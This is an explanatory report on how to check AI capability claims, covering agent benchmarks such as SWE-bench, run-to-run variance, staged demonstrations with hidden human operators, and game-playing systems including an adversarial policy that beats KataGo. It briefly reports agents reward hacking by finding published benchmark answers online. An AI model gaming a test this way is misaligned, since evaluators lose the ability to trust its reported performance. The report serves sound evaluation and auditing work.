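# Verifying Capability Claims for AI Agents, Game-Playing Systems and Demonstrations

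## What a capability claim says and what it takes to check one

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a kind of task, beyond the attempts its developer has shown. The evidence may be a win in a game, a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts), or a demonstration (a chosen attempt, video or finished product). Many recent claims are about agents, which are AI systems that take many actions in sequence to reach a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Outsiders have to decide how much of a claim to believe, usually without having run the system.

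Accurate evidence can still mislead. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, includes a set of airline help-desk tasks. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should recognize and refuse them. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a program that always returned an empty response. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35%. The 38% was counted correctly, but it did not show skill at airline support, because the program could not look up a ticket.

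### Four steps from a run to an ability

Every capability claim depends on someone running a system, giving it a task, scoring the result, and inferring a general ability from the score. A mistake at any step is enough to make the claim unreliable.

The first step in checking a capability claim is to identify the system it describes. Announcements tend to name only a model, but a language model on its own just produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that sets what the model sees, which tools it has and what it remembers. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and the harness together. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites GPT-4 scores on one coding benchmark that range from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

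A model's score also depends on elicitation, the work testers do to draw out its best performance, for instance by rewording instructions or allowing more time to reason. Too little elicitation can leave some of the model's ability hidden. Testers can also inflate the score by tuning their setup on the same questions they use for the reported results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and reporting results only on the remaining 20–30%, which the testers have not looked at.

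A task has what Zhu and colleagues call task validity if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability the task is meant to test. The airline tasks failed this condition because a program without the ability passed. An impossible task that the benchmark's makers believe is possible also fails it, because even an agent with the ability can't solve it. Another problem is contamination, where test tasks or their answers have appeared in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the exam questions and solutions beforehand, since they may not memorize the answers but will do better than students who never saw them. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose tasks are kept secret from developers and out of training data. NIST, the US standards agency, announced a testing program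 of this kind in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Grading must meet the condition of outcome validity, which means that a passing score shows that the task was done. In Anthropic's example of an agent that books flights, the agent's last message may announce a booking, but the grader should look for the reservation in the airline's database. Agents can also raise the score without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found eight cases on one web-research benchmark in which agents had located the published answers online.

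Even a sound score means little without a baseline, the human or system it is compared with. A score of 10% might be good on a test that experts mostly fail.

A capability claim usually depends on two inferences, one from the benchmark to an ability and one from the ability to practical use. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that good evidence for the ability does not show that a benchmark result will hold in practice, and that stronger claims need more evidence. For example, a good score on repairing known bugs is decent evidence that an agent can repair bugs, but it doesn't show that a company could give the agent a programmer's work, which includes finding out what the customer wants.

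### How SWE-bench turns a patch into a percentage

SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark with fairly strict scoring, is an example of the steps in practice. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and it came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks.

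A task then goes like this:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code from before the repair. In one task, the issue reports that a function called `kernS`, in an algebra library, crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`.
2. The agent searches the code for the fault and edits it. The result is a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change.
3. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of them fail on the old code and should now pass; for `kernS`, such a test checks that the function returns the right expression. Others passed all along and must still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else.
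4. If every test passes, the task counts as resolved. A patch that fails one test earns nothing.
5. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks, or about 45. It wrote patches from files that a search program had picked out as likely to be relevant, whereas current agents explore the code themselves. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's makers released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for fairness. By early 2026 leading models were resolving about 80% of them. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 because of contamination and faulty tests.

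A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified means that the agent's patches passed the tests on 400 of 500 tasks from well-known Python projects. Most of the repairs are small. The developers who screened the tasks estimated that fewer than 10% would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. They did not measure how many of the tasks a human would get right, but OpenAI expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than all of them. The score alone therefore does not show whether the agent is better or worse than an engineer even at this kind of repair, let alone at the rest of the job.

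### One success in ten runs

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, and its transcript is the step-by-step record. Two runs with identical settings can end differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation across 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They ran the whole benchmark ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, harness and settings. For a given combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Switching off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words did not remove the spread. If a developer runs the benchmark only once, a gain of two points, which is ten tasks, may be due to chance.

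Five hundred tasks average out most of the luck. A demonstration often consists of a single task, and the developer picks the run.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 15% of its runs at some task, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%, in ten runs and above 95% in 19. A video of a successful run would be genuine. But a developer whose agent succeeds 80% of the time has about the same chance of getting such a video in one run as the first developer has in ten. A viewer cannot tell the two agents apart from the video because it doesn't show how many runs each developer made.

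Researchers therefore distinguish two rates, written pass@k and pass^k. The former is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, the latter the chance that all k do. If someone has made N runs at a task and c of them succeeded, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Take ten runs with six successes. The estimated success rate for a single run is 60%. For three runs, the chance of at least one success comes out at 97% and the chance of three successes at 17%. All of these describe the same agent on the same evidence, so a claim that leaves out which one it reports is close to useless.

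Which success rate matters depends on how the agent will be used. If an easy and reliable check can pick the good attempt out of ten, one success in ten may be enough. But a customer who brings an agent one request a day needs it to work every time, and Anthropic notes that an agent with a 75% success rate succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

Raising a single success rate to a power works for one task but can be badly wrong for a benchmark average, because success rates differ between tasks. In an average run, a coding model called DeepSWE-preview resolved 34.4% of the tasks. If it had a 34.4% chance of resolving each task in every run, it would resolve 88% of the tasks at least once in five runs and 0.5% in all five. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent evidently solves some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever, and luck decides the rest.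 The stronger Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% in an average run, 76.2% at least once in five runs and 49.1% in all five.

### Tests that hide an ability

Failures can also mislead. The agent with a 15% success rate fails all ten of its runs about one time in five, and a tester who stopped there might report that it cannot do the task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when no successes are recorded, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k, even though the true rate may not be. Ten straight failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above roughly 26%.

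More runs will not correct a faulty test. CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which agents reproduce the computations in published research papers. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. Then a researcher at Anthropic found that the grader had rejected answers such as 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced their results exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. The model was therefore already capable of the higher score when it was first tested, although the change of harness means that grading errors may not explain the whole difference.

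In this case the developer looked for the fault. Developers have good reason to investigate a score that seems too low and much less reason to investigate one that seems too high, so corrections that come only from them will mostly raise scores. Outsiders find many errors in both directions. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

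### What an outside checker needs

The strongest check is a replication, in which an independent party repeats the result under stated conditions. For an agent, that takes six things.

- The same version of the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the model behind an unchanged name without notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that overloaded providers may substitute a weaker model, and that updates in the middle of a test can invalidate earlier results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checkers to record the version, provider and settings, and to see whether a small trial roughly matches published scores before going further.
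- The harness, or a description good enough to rebuild it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, where that research group explains how it runs the benchmark independently, notes a significant upgrade to its harness in February 2026. A score from before that date and one from after it differ in more than the model.
- The full transcripts. A score cannot show that an agent looked up the answer. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, recommends searching transcripts for cheating, with AI tools to help where there are too many to read. Transcripts also expose testers' own mistakes: Kapoor and colleagues discovered from theirs that one harness had been showing agents actual test examples, and threw those results out.
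- The number of attempts, including the failed and unpublished ones, and how the developer chose the run on show.
- The cost. On a web-navigation benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues spent $171 testing one agent and $1,577 testing another, and the two finished within two percentage points of each other.
- Tasks that the developer did not choose and has not seen. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports a best score of 19.25% on recent GitHub issues, against 43.20% on SWE-bench Verified. Perhaps the new issues were just harder. But within the new set, the best agent resolved 22.96% of the issues from projects that SWE-bench had used and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally simpler. That looks more like familiarity.

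Outsiders rarely get all six. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, their access still depends on the developer's discretion and often amounts to sending the model requests and reading the replies, under tight rate limits and short deadlines. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists full internal reports and transcripts among the things companies could share with evaluators, and estimates that the most experimental kinds of testing will need more than 20 business days. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that developers who cannot publish their full results explain what else they can offer, such as a representative sample or controlled access, and what limits remain.

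## Edited videos and hidden human workers

Most people first see a capability claim in a short video or live demonstration. Neither comes with a transcript or a count of attempts, so viewers assume that the video runs at normal speed, that the system received the inputs they saw, and that nobody helped it. A developer can benefit from a wrong assumption without altering a single frame, and it often takes a lawsuit or a persistent reporter to find out which assumption was wrong.

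### Tesla's drive to Palo Alto

In October 2016 Tesla released a nearly four-minute video of a Model X travelling through side streets, along a highway and into a parking lot. A man sits in the front and, according to Fortune (2023), never takes the steering wheel. In the video's text, Tesla says he is there only for legal reasons and adds, "The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

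The fullest account of how Tesla made the film comes from Ashok Elluswamy, its director of software for Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He testified in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a 2018 crash that killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, and Claims Journal (2023) carried Reuters' report on the transcript. Elluswamy said Tesla had used 3D mapping on a route chosen in advance, from a house in Menlo Park, California, to its headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers had to take over during test runs, and a test car hit a fence in Tesla's lot when the team tried to show it parking with no driver. Elluswamy answered "It does not" when asked whether the film showed how Autopilot performed in the cars Tesla was then selling.

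The New York Times had published the first account of the mapping and the crash in 2021, citing anonymous sources. The public had no account from a named Tesla employee until 2023, and the film stayed on the company's website in the meantime.

Musk and Tesla did not respond to Reuters. Elluswamy testified that the film was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system". The Drive adds that Musk reportedly told staff the release would show what the car would be able to do later. That would be a reasonable defence if the film had been labelled as a preview, but it used the present tense.

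The reported testimony does not mention a hidden driver, so a specially prepared car probably did complete a mapped route at least once without anybody steering. That was respectable engineering for 2016, but Tesla's customers could not buy it, and it was a much smaller achievement than a car that drives itself.

### Google's film of Gemini

Google released the video *Hands-on with Gemini* in December 2023, when it launched its Gemini family of AI models. In the video, a person chats while drawing, moving objects around a table and making hand gestures, and a synthetic voice comments almost at once. Viewers would think the model was following live video and listening to speech. Google did disclose in the YouTube description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the model's answers.

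Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked Google how it had made the video. A spokesperson replied that the company had used "still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", so the model had received neither speech nor moving video.

Google's developer blog gave some of the prompts. In the film, a hand makes three gestures and the voice announces a game of rock, paper, scissors. In the blog's version, the model received three still pictures, one of each gesture, with a written question about what the person was doing and a hint that it was a game. In another scene, the person asks whether drawings of the Sun, Saturn and Earth are in the right order. The written prompt also told the model to consider the distance from the Sun.

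These changes make the task easier in ways viewers could not guess. A person who picks three good frames has already found the moments that matter, which is a large part of understanding a video. The hint rules out most other answers. Because the delays were removed, the film is not evidence that the model could respond quickly enough for a conversation.

Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, responded on X that the prompts and outputs were "real, shortened for brevity", and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. Nothing in the blog post suggests that Google invented the answers. But unlike shortening an answer, shortening a prompt may hide help that the model was given.

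In May 2024 Google showed Project Astra, a prototype assistant that answered spoken questions about what a phone's camera was showing. Google stated that each of the demo video's two parts was a single take in real time. The ability that the 2023 film implied was evidently within reach, even though that film wasn't evidence for it.

### Nate's one-tap checkout

Unlike viewers of the Tesla and Google videos, investors in Nate, a New York startup, could try the product. According to the US government, this did not protect them.

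Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. Its app was supposed to let people buy from any online shop with a single tap, while AI chose the size, filled in the address and confirmed the order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Saniger in April 2025, and federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he pitched early investors an assistant "able to transact online without human intervention". He also told one fund that the average order took ten seconds.

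In February 2020, an employee of another fund asked how often a human needed to get involved. Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. These figures assumed "a user base that fairly represents the entire world". Nate had not yet opened the app to the general public, so it had no such user base, and the percentages can't have been a plain count of its orders. The investor needed to know how many orders had been placed in the past month and how many of them had involved a human worker.

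The SEC alleges that people were involved in virtually all of the purchases. Contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, entered them by hand. In June 2021, as Nate was closing a funding round of about $34 million, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

The complaint also describes the demonstrations. While investors tried the app, engineers stood by to push a test purchase through. Saniger gave the engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete any later orders promptly. The employee who had asked about human involvement made a purchase, it went through, and the fund invested $4 million.

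In the terms used for benchmarks, this test had outcome validity, because the order really was placed, but it lacked task validity, because an order could succeed without any AI. More test purchases would have had the same flaw. Checking Nate's internal records would have helped. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate, and that Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. There were also clues outside the company's computers. PhilSTAR Life quotes a passage of the indictment about a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021, which left Nate with a backlog of purchases and led Saniger to order a backup call center in Romania. The backlog suggested that people were processing the orders, since a disaster at a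 call center would not normally delay purchases made by software.

Nate did automate a significant portion of its purchases from the fall of 2021, using what the SEC calls bots, programs that work only on websites they have been specifically trained on. But Saniger had told investors about neural networks that could use a shopping site as a customer does. He had himself distinguished such a system, in an early pitch, from bots that fail when a shop redesigns its page. Even a truthful automation rate from that period would therefore not have supported his larger claim.

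The scheme began to fail in June 2022, when the news site The Information published an article questioning Nate's use of AI. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, which draws on the government's filings, Saniger responded that humans completed purchases only in certain "edge cases" and also helped with payment risk and training the AI. Nate could not raise more money and closed in January 2023, after investors had put in more than $42 million.

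These are all still allegations. Saniger pleaded not guilty, as MLex reported in *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and a $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain. In mid-2026 Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, said the criminal and civil cases were both still in their early stages, with pretrial motions due in September and a status conference set for November 5. The firm called the matter the first of its kind to head toward trial instead of a settlement.

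### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Cases like Nate's make the next story about hidden workers easy to believe. Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed startup, sold websites and mobile apps that it said it built with help from an AI called Natasha. When the company went bankrupt in 2025, news outlets around the world reported that Natasha had really been 700 engineers in India.

Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, repeated the story that Builder.ai used human programmers to fake an AI, then retracted it after talking to former Builder.ai engineers. *The Pulse #137* (Orosz, 2025) first explains why faking such a product would be impractical. A programmer needs perhaps 10 to 30 minutes to answer a request for code, and no customer who waits that long will think a machine is replying. The company could demand answers within three minutes and let its programmers use any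 tool they liked. But this was 2024, so they would paste the request into a language model, and the company would have no reason to pay them.

Nate's customers, by contrast, tapped a button and put the phone away, so a slow human worker was hard to notice. Also, no language model in 2020 could have done the work more cheaply.

According to the engineers, Natasha's code generator was a real program. It broke a customer's idea into tasks, had a language model plan each one, wrote tests, generated code using GPT and Claude models, and submitted the code for review only if the tests passed. About 15 people worked on the generator, and they maintained their own coding benchmarks to decide which model to use.

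The hundreds of programmers also existed. Builder.ai hired between 500 and 1,000 of them through outsourcing firms in India, Vietnam, Romania and other countries, and they built apps for its customers. The company advertised their work as part of its service. In a 2021 presentation, Natasha promised that "me and my network of geeks" would build the customer's app. Orosz thinks the figure of 700 probably started as a count of these contractors. The Financial Times traced the viral version to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no history of reporting.

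The accusation that Builder.ai had overstated its revenue contributed to the company's collapse. The Financial Times reported that it had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million and would restate its 2023 sales from $180 million to roughly $45 million. Lenders seized its remaining cash.

Orosz relies heavily on former employees, who have reputations to protect. His technical argument does not depend on their accounts, but it covers only the years since language models became good at code. In 2019, The Wall Street Journal reported that the same company, then called Engineer.ai, was using human engineers for much of the work it credited to AI. That report may be one reason so few people checked the new one, but it is poor evidence about a product the company announced four years later.

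### A robot with an operator in the next room

Hidden help is a particular problem with robots because a person can control one remotely, out of the audience's sight. 1X, a California company, began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a humanoid home robot priced at $20,000. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do in person. It took more than a minute to fetch her a bottle of water from the fridge and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

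1X told Stern who was controlling NEO, and it told buyers they could book a company employee to guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. A demonstration disclosed as remotely operated is useful evidence about the robot's hardware. NEO's hands can grip a glass, and its legs can cross a kitchen, if slowly. Stern's visit established nothing about the software that is supposed to replace the operator, and she made that clear in her report. Without her explanation, a ten-second clip of the same footage on social media would appear to show a robot doing the dishes on its own.

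### What would make a video evidence

An honest, uncut video can show that something happened once, which is useful evidence when the claim is that the thing is possible at all. But even that depends on what is outside the frame. Nikola, a truck maker, released a video in which a prototype seemed to drive along a road. According to the SEC, it was rolling downhill. Nikola paid $125 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

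A video does not show how many takes failed, so the developer has to state the number. It is better still to announce the task in advance and publish every attempt. At 95% confidence, one success in a single announced attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, while ten successes in ten attempts rule out rates below about 74%.

Cuts and playback speed are easier to disclose, but developers often fail to disclose them and face no consequences. Builder.ai's April 2024 video of its code generator contains a cut between the request and the finished code. Former engineers told Orosz that the system ran for a few minutes in between. The cut is harmless if the claim is that the program can write the code, but misleading if the claim is that it does so while the customer waits. An on-screen clock would show how long the program took. The Information reported that critics also raised the question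 of time about a video of Devin, announced as the first AI software engineer, doing a freelance job.

Developers should publish inputs in full, word for word, with any images or files, so that outsiders can enter the same thing once they have access to the system. Calling a system "autonomous" is too vague about human help. The developer should state who could intervene, whether they did, and what they had prepared beforehand. Tesla's film would have been less exciting with an honest caption, but the company would have had much less to explain in court. This caption would have been enough: "Experimental software on a route we mapped in advance. Drivers had to take over in earlier runs."

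A video's caption comes from the developer and may be false. The SEC alleges that Nate's founder gave a false answer to a direct question from someone about to invest $4 million. When the stakes are that high, an outsider checking the system should choose the task on the spot, know where everyone with access to the system is during the demonstration, and read the logs afterwards.

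## Victories over human champions in Dota 2, StarCraft II and Go

A public match against a champion is better evidence of ability than a promotional film because the opponent wants to win, the audience sees the whole game, and the rules decide the result. Between 2016 and 2019, programs from OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, beat leading professionals at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. The wins were genuine, but people argued about the conditions of play and how much a win proved. Later tests settled some of those arguments.

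The programs learned largely through self-play, in which a program plays a huge number of games against versions of itself and training reinforces the choices that led to wins. OpenAI's Dota program played about 45,000 years' worth of games in ten months.

### OpenAI Five and its 17 heroes

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a structure in the other team's base.

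OpenAI started with one-on-one Dota 2 games. In August 2017 its bot won 6–0 against Sumail, a top player of that format, who called it unbeatable. OpenAI then invited players at a tournament to beat the bot by any means. They played over 1,000 games and, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), found three kinds of trick that worked. In one, the player got the bot's computer-controlled soldiers to chase him around the map, dozens at a time, until the bot lost its tower.

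The five-player program, OpenAI Five, appeared in public a year later. OpenAI (2018) reported that the program won two games against a strong team with four members who had played professionally. It lost a third game, in which the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for it. Later that month it lost both of its games against much better teams at The International, the annual world championship.

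The rule for couriers, the units that deliver items, had also changed. In the earlier match, each of the program's heroes had its own invulnerable courier. The championship games used the normal rule, which gave each team a single courier that the enemy could kill. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the extra couriers had kept bringing healing items, so the program's heroes could attack almost without pause. OpenAI had started training under the normal rule less than a week before the championship games. It did not think the change caused the defeats, but the opponents had changed too, and two games are too few to tell.

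In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five as the first AI system to defeat the world champions at an esports game. It also reports that both teams chose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and that OpenAI had removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts steered the courier and decided the order in which the program's heroes bought items. The program received all its information as data at every step, whereas a human has to click around the map to see it. Berner and colleagues don't believe this gave the program a significant advantage.

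The small hero pool probably mattered most. In 2018, when the pool had 18 heroes, OpenAI Five chose its heroes using win estimates for all of the roughly 11 million possible match-ups. With 117 heroes, there would be more than 20 quadrillion. OpenAI (2019) says that it tried to expand the pool by training with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, and that play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of Dota players. That is well below professional level, so OpenAI went back to 17 heroes. OpenAI thought the problem could be solved, but it retired the program from competition without solving it.

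Two wins in two games are also weak evidence, since at 95% confidence they rule out only win rates below about 22%. The blog post *openai finals* (2019) notes that one ranking placed OG 11th at the time, but adds that OpenAI Five had also beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private. If OpenAI left out no defeats, that makes eight wins in eight games, which rules out win rates below about 69%. The program was clearly competitive with professionals under these rules.

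The result might not have held over more games. After the match, an interviewer asked N0tail, one of OG's players, whether the team could win at least one of five more games. N0tail was sure it could, and believed that in a series of 50, OG would start winning "very very reliably".

OG never got to play the 50 games, but OpenAI let anyone play OpenAI Five for four days. It did so because, as Berner and colleagues write, a single match against champions does not prove "a broad understanding" of what human players can come up with. In all, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. That total includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Without those, the program still won 99.0%.

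Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 victories over the program, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that a single team won ten of them. These games are more informative than the overall win rate because OpenAI wanted to learn whether anybody could beat the program reliably, and an average over thousands of casual challengers is little help in answering that. Ten wins by one team suggest that it had found a repeatable way to win. Confirming this would require knowing how often the same team lost and giving the best teams more than three days to play.

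### AlphaStar before and after the camera

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players build an economy and an army, using one of three races with different units. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, known as TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each the month before. DeepMind wrote in *AlphaStar* (2019) that the matches took place "without any game restrictions".

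AlphaStar's matches against the professionals used the normal rules of StarCraft II, but the match-up was limited. Every game was on the same map, with both sides playing the Protoss race, and TLO specialized in a different race. The professionals also faced a new version of AlphaStar in each game, so neither could use an opponent's habits against it in the next one.

The larger complaint was that AlphaStar received a list of all visible units across the entire map, while a human player sees one part of the map at a time and has to move a camera to see the rest. DeepMind disclosed this and trained another version that also had to move a camera. MaNa beat that version in a live match on the day of the announcement.

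DeepMind nevertheless concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not through speed or its view of the map. Its evidence was that the camera version scored almost as high on an internal leaderboard. But that version had just lost its only match against a professional. The loss doesn't prove that the map view explained the earlier wins, since the camera version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, suspects that both the camera and the short training contributed to the loss.

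DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later it clarified that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human's.

Korzekwa checked the replays to see what the actions were. In the second game against MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds, and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa reached that peak early in the game by switching rapidly between two selections without giving any orders. AlphaStar reached its peak by giving precise commands to individual units in the battle that probably won the game. In each of its five wins over MaNa, AlphaStar had a combat burst of nearly 500 or more. Korzekwa found no professional who clearly exceeded 400–450 in combat, and found one who had won a game with a peak of 215. Korzekwa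 concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but warns that this is harder to establish than many of DeepMind's critics assumed.

DeepMind then ran a much better test, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, October 2019).

| | Matches announced in January 2019 | *Nature* study |
|---|---|---|
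| View | All visible units on the map at once | One camera view at a time |
| Action limit | Looser | 22 actions in any five seconds |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, for and against |
| Maps | One | Four |
| Opponents | Two professionals, by arrangement | Ladder players who had opted in but did not know which opponent was AlphaStar |
| Result | 10–0, then a loss with the camera | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

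The ladder is StarCraft II's official online ranking system, which pairs players of similar strength. The final version of AlphaStar played 30 ladder games with each race under anonymous accounts. Its ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all in Grandmaster, the top league. DeepMind released the replays.

The new limits were not perfectly neutral, because one of AlphaStar's actions can count as up to three on the game's own counter, which makes the cap looser than it sounds. TLO judged the conditions fair, but by then he was advising DeepMind and was a co-author of the study. The games are available for anyone who wants to check his judgment.

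The study supports a narrower claim than the January headlines made. About 90,000 players were active enough on the European server to have a rank, so "above 99.8%" means that up to 180 of them could have ranked higher than AlphaStar. TLO was one of those who did, with a rating of about 6,336. Anonymity kept opponents from playing differently against a machine, but it also kept them from hunting for its weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues state that their conditions do not directly measure how far a player could exploit AlphaStar in repeated games. MaNa said in DeepMind's October announcement that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

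### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

In Go, outsiders eventually ran the test that was missing for Dota 2 and StarCraft II. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a world champion in 2016. By 2022, the strongest Go program that anyone could download was KataGo, which uses similar methods. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to train an opponent solely to beat KataGo.

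KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches possible continuations, and the amount of searching is measured in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

They trained the opponent as follows:

1. They began with a network that knew nothing about Go. They did not copy KataGo's network, because they wanted to find its weaknesses and had no use for a second strong player.
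2. The opponent played game after game against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. Self-play tends to produce a good all-round player, whereas this procedure rewards anything that beats one particular program.
3. When the opponent searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues allowed themselves to feed positions into that network, but not to look at its internal settings.
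4. A beginner would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn very slowly. So the opponent first faced an early version from KataGo's published training history. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more.

The first opponent trained this way won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule restricting when KataGo may pass, and the same opponent lost all 1,000 games. They then repeated the training against the repaired program.

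The second opponent exploited a real weakness in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo could usually prevent this if it responded in time, but it does not detect the threat. It estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when the game is already lost.

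This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo somewhat, but the opponent still won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so adding search is not a practical fix.

Human amateurs beat the program that Wang and colleagues had trained to defeat KataGo. The program had never learned to play Go well, only to steer KataGo into this one mistake, which people don't make. The amateurs' wins are an important part of the evidence because they rule out the explanation that the program was a stronger Go player than KataGo.

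People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the opponent's games and then played without computer help on a public Go server. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the project, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that head start would be practically certain to beat anyone.

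Other players have since used the method against several strong Go programs. When Wang and colleagues tested the trained opponent on programs it had not trained against, it did much worse, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. So the weakness is common to these programs, but exploiting it in a new one takes some adaptation, which humans did better than the trained opponent.

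These findings have been checked very thoroughly. The code and many of the games are public, anyone could play against a bot running the opponent for a month, and David Wu, who created KataGo, independently confirmed both weaknesses.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the old opponent could not win one game in 50 against the new network, even when KataGo searched very little.

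KataGo had by then trained on the attack, so the old opponent was no longer a fair test of whether the weakness was fixed, just as a contaminated benchmark is not a fair test of ability. Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further against the repaired networks, for about half as much training as before. It then won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings.

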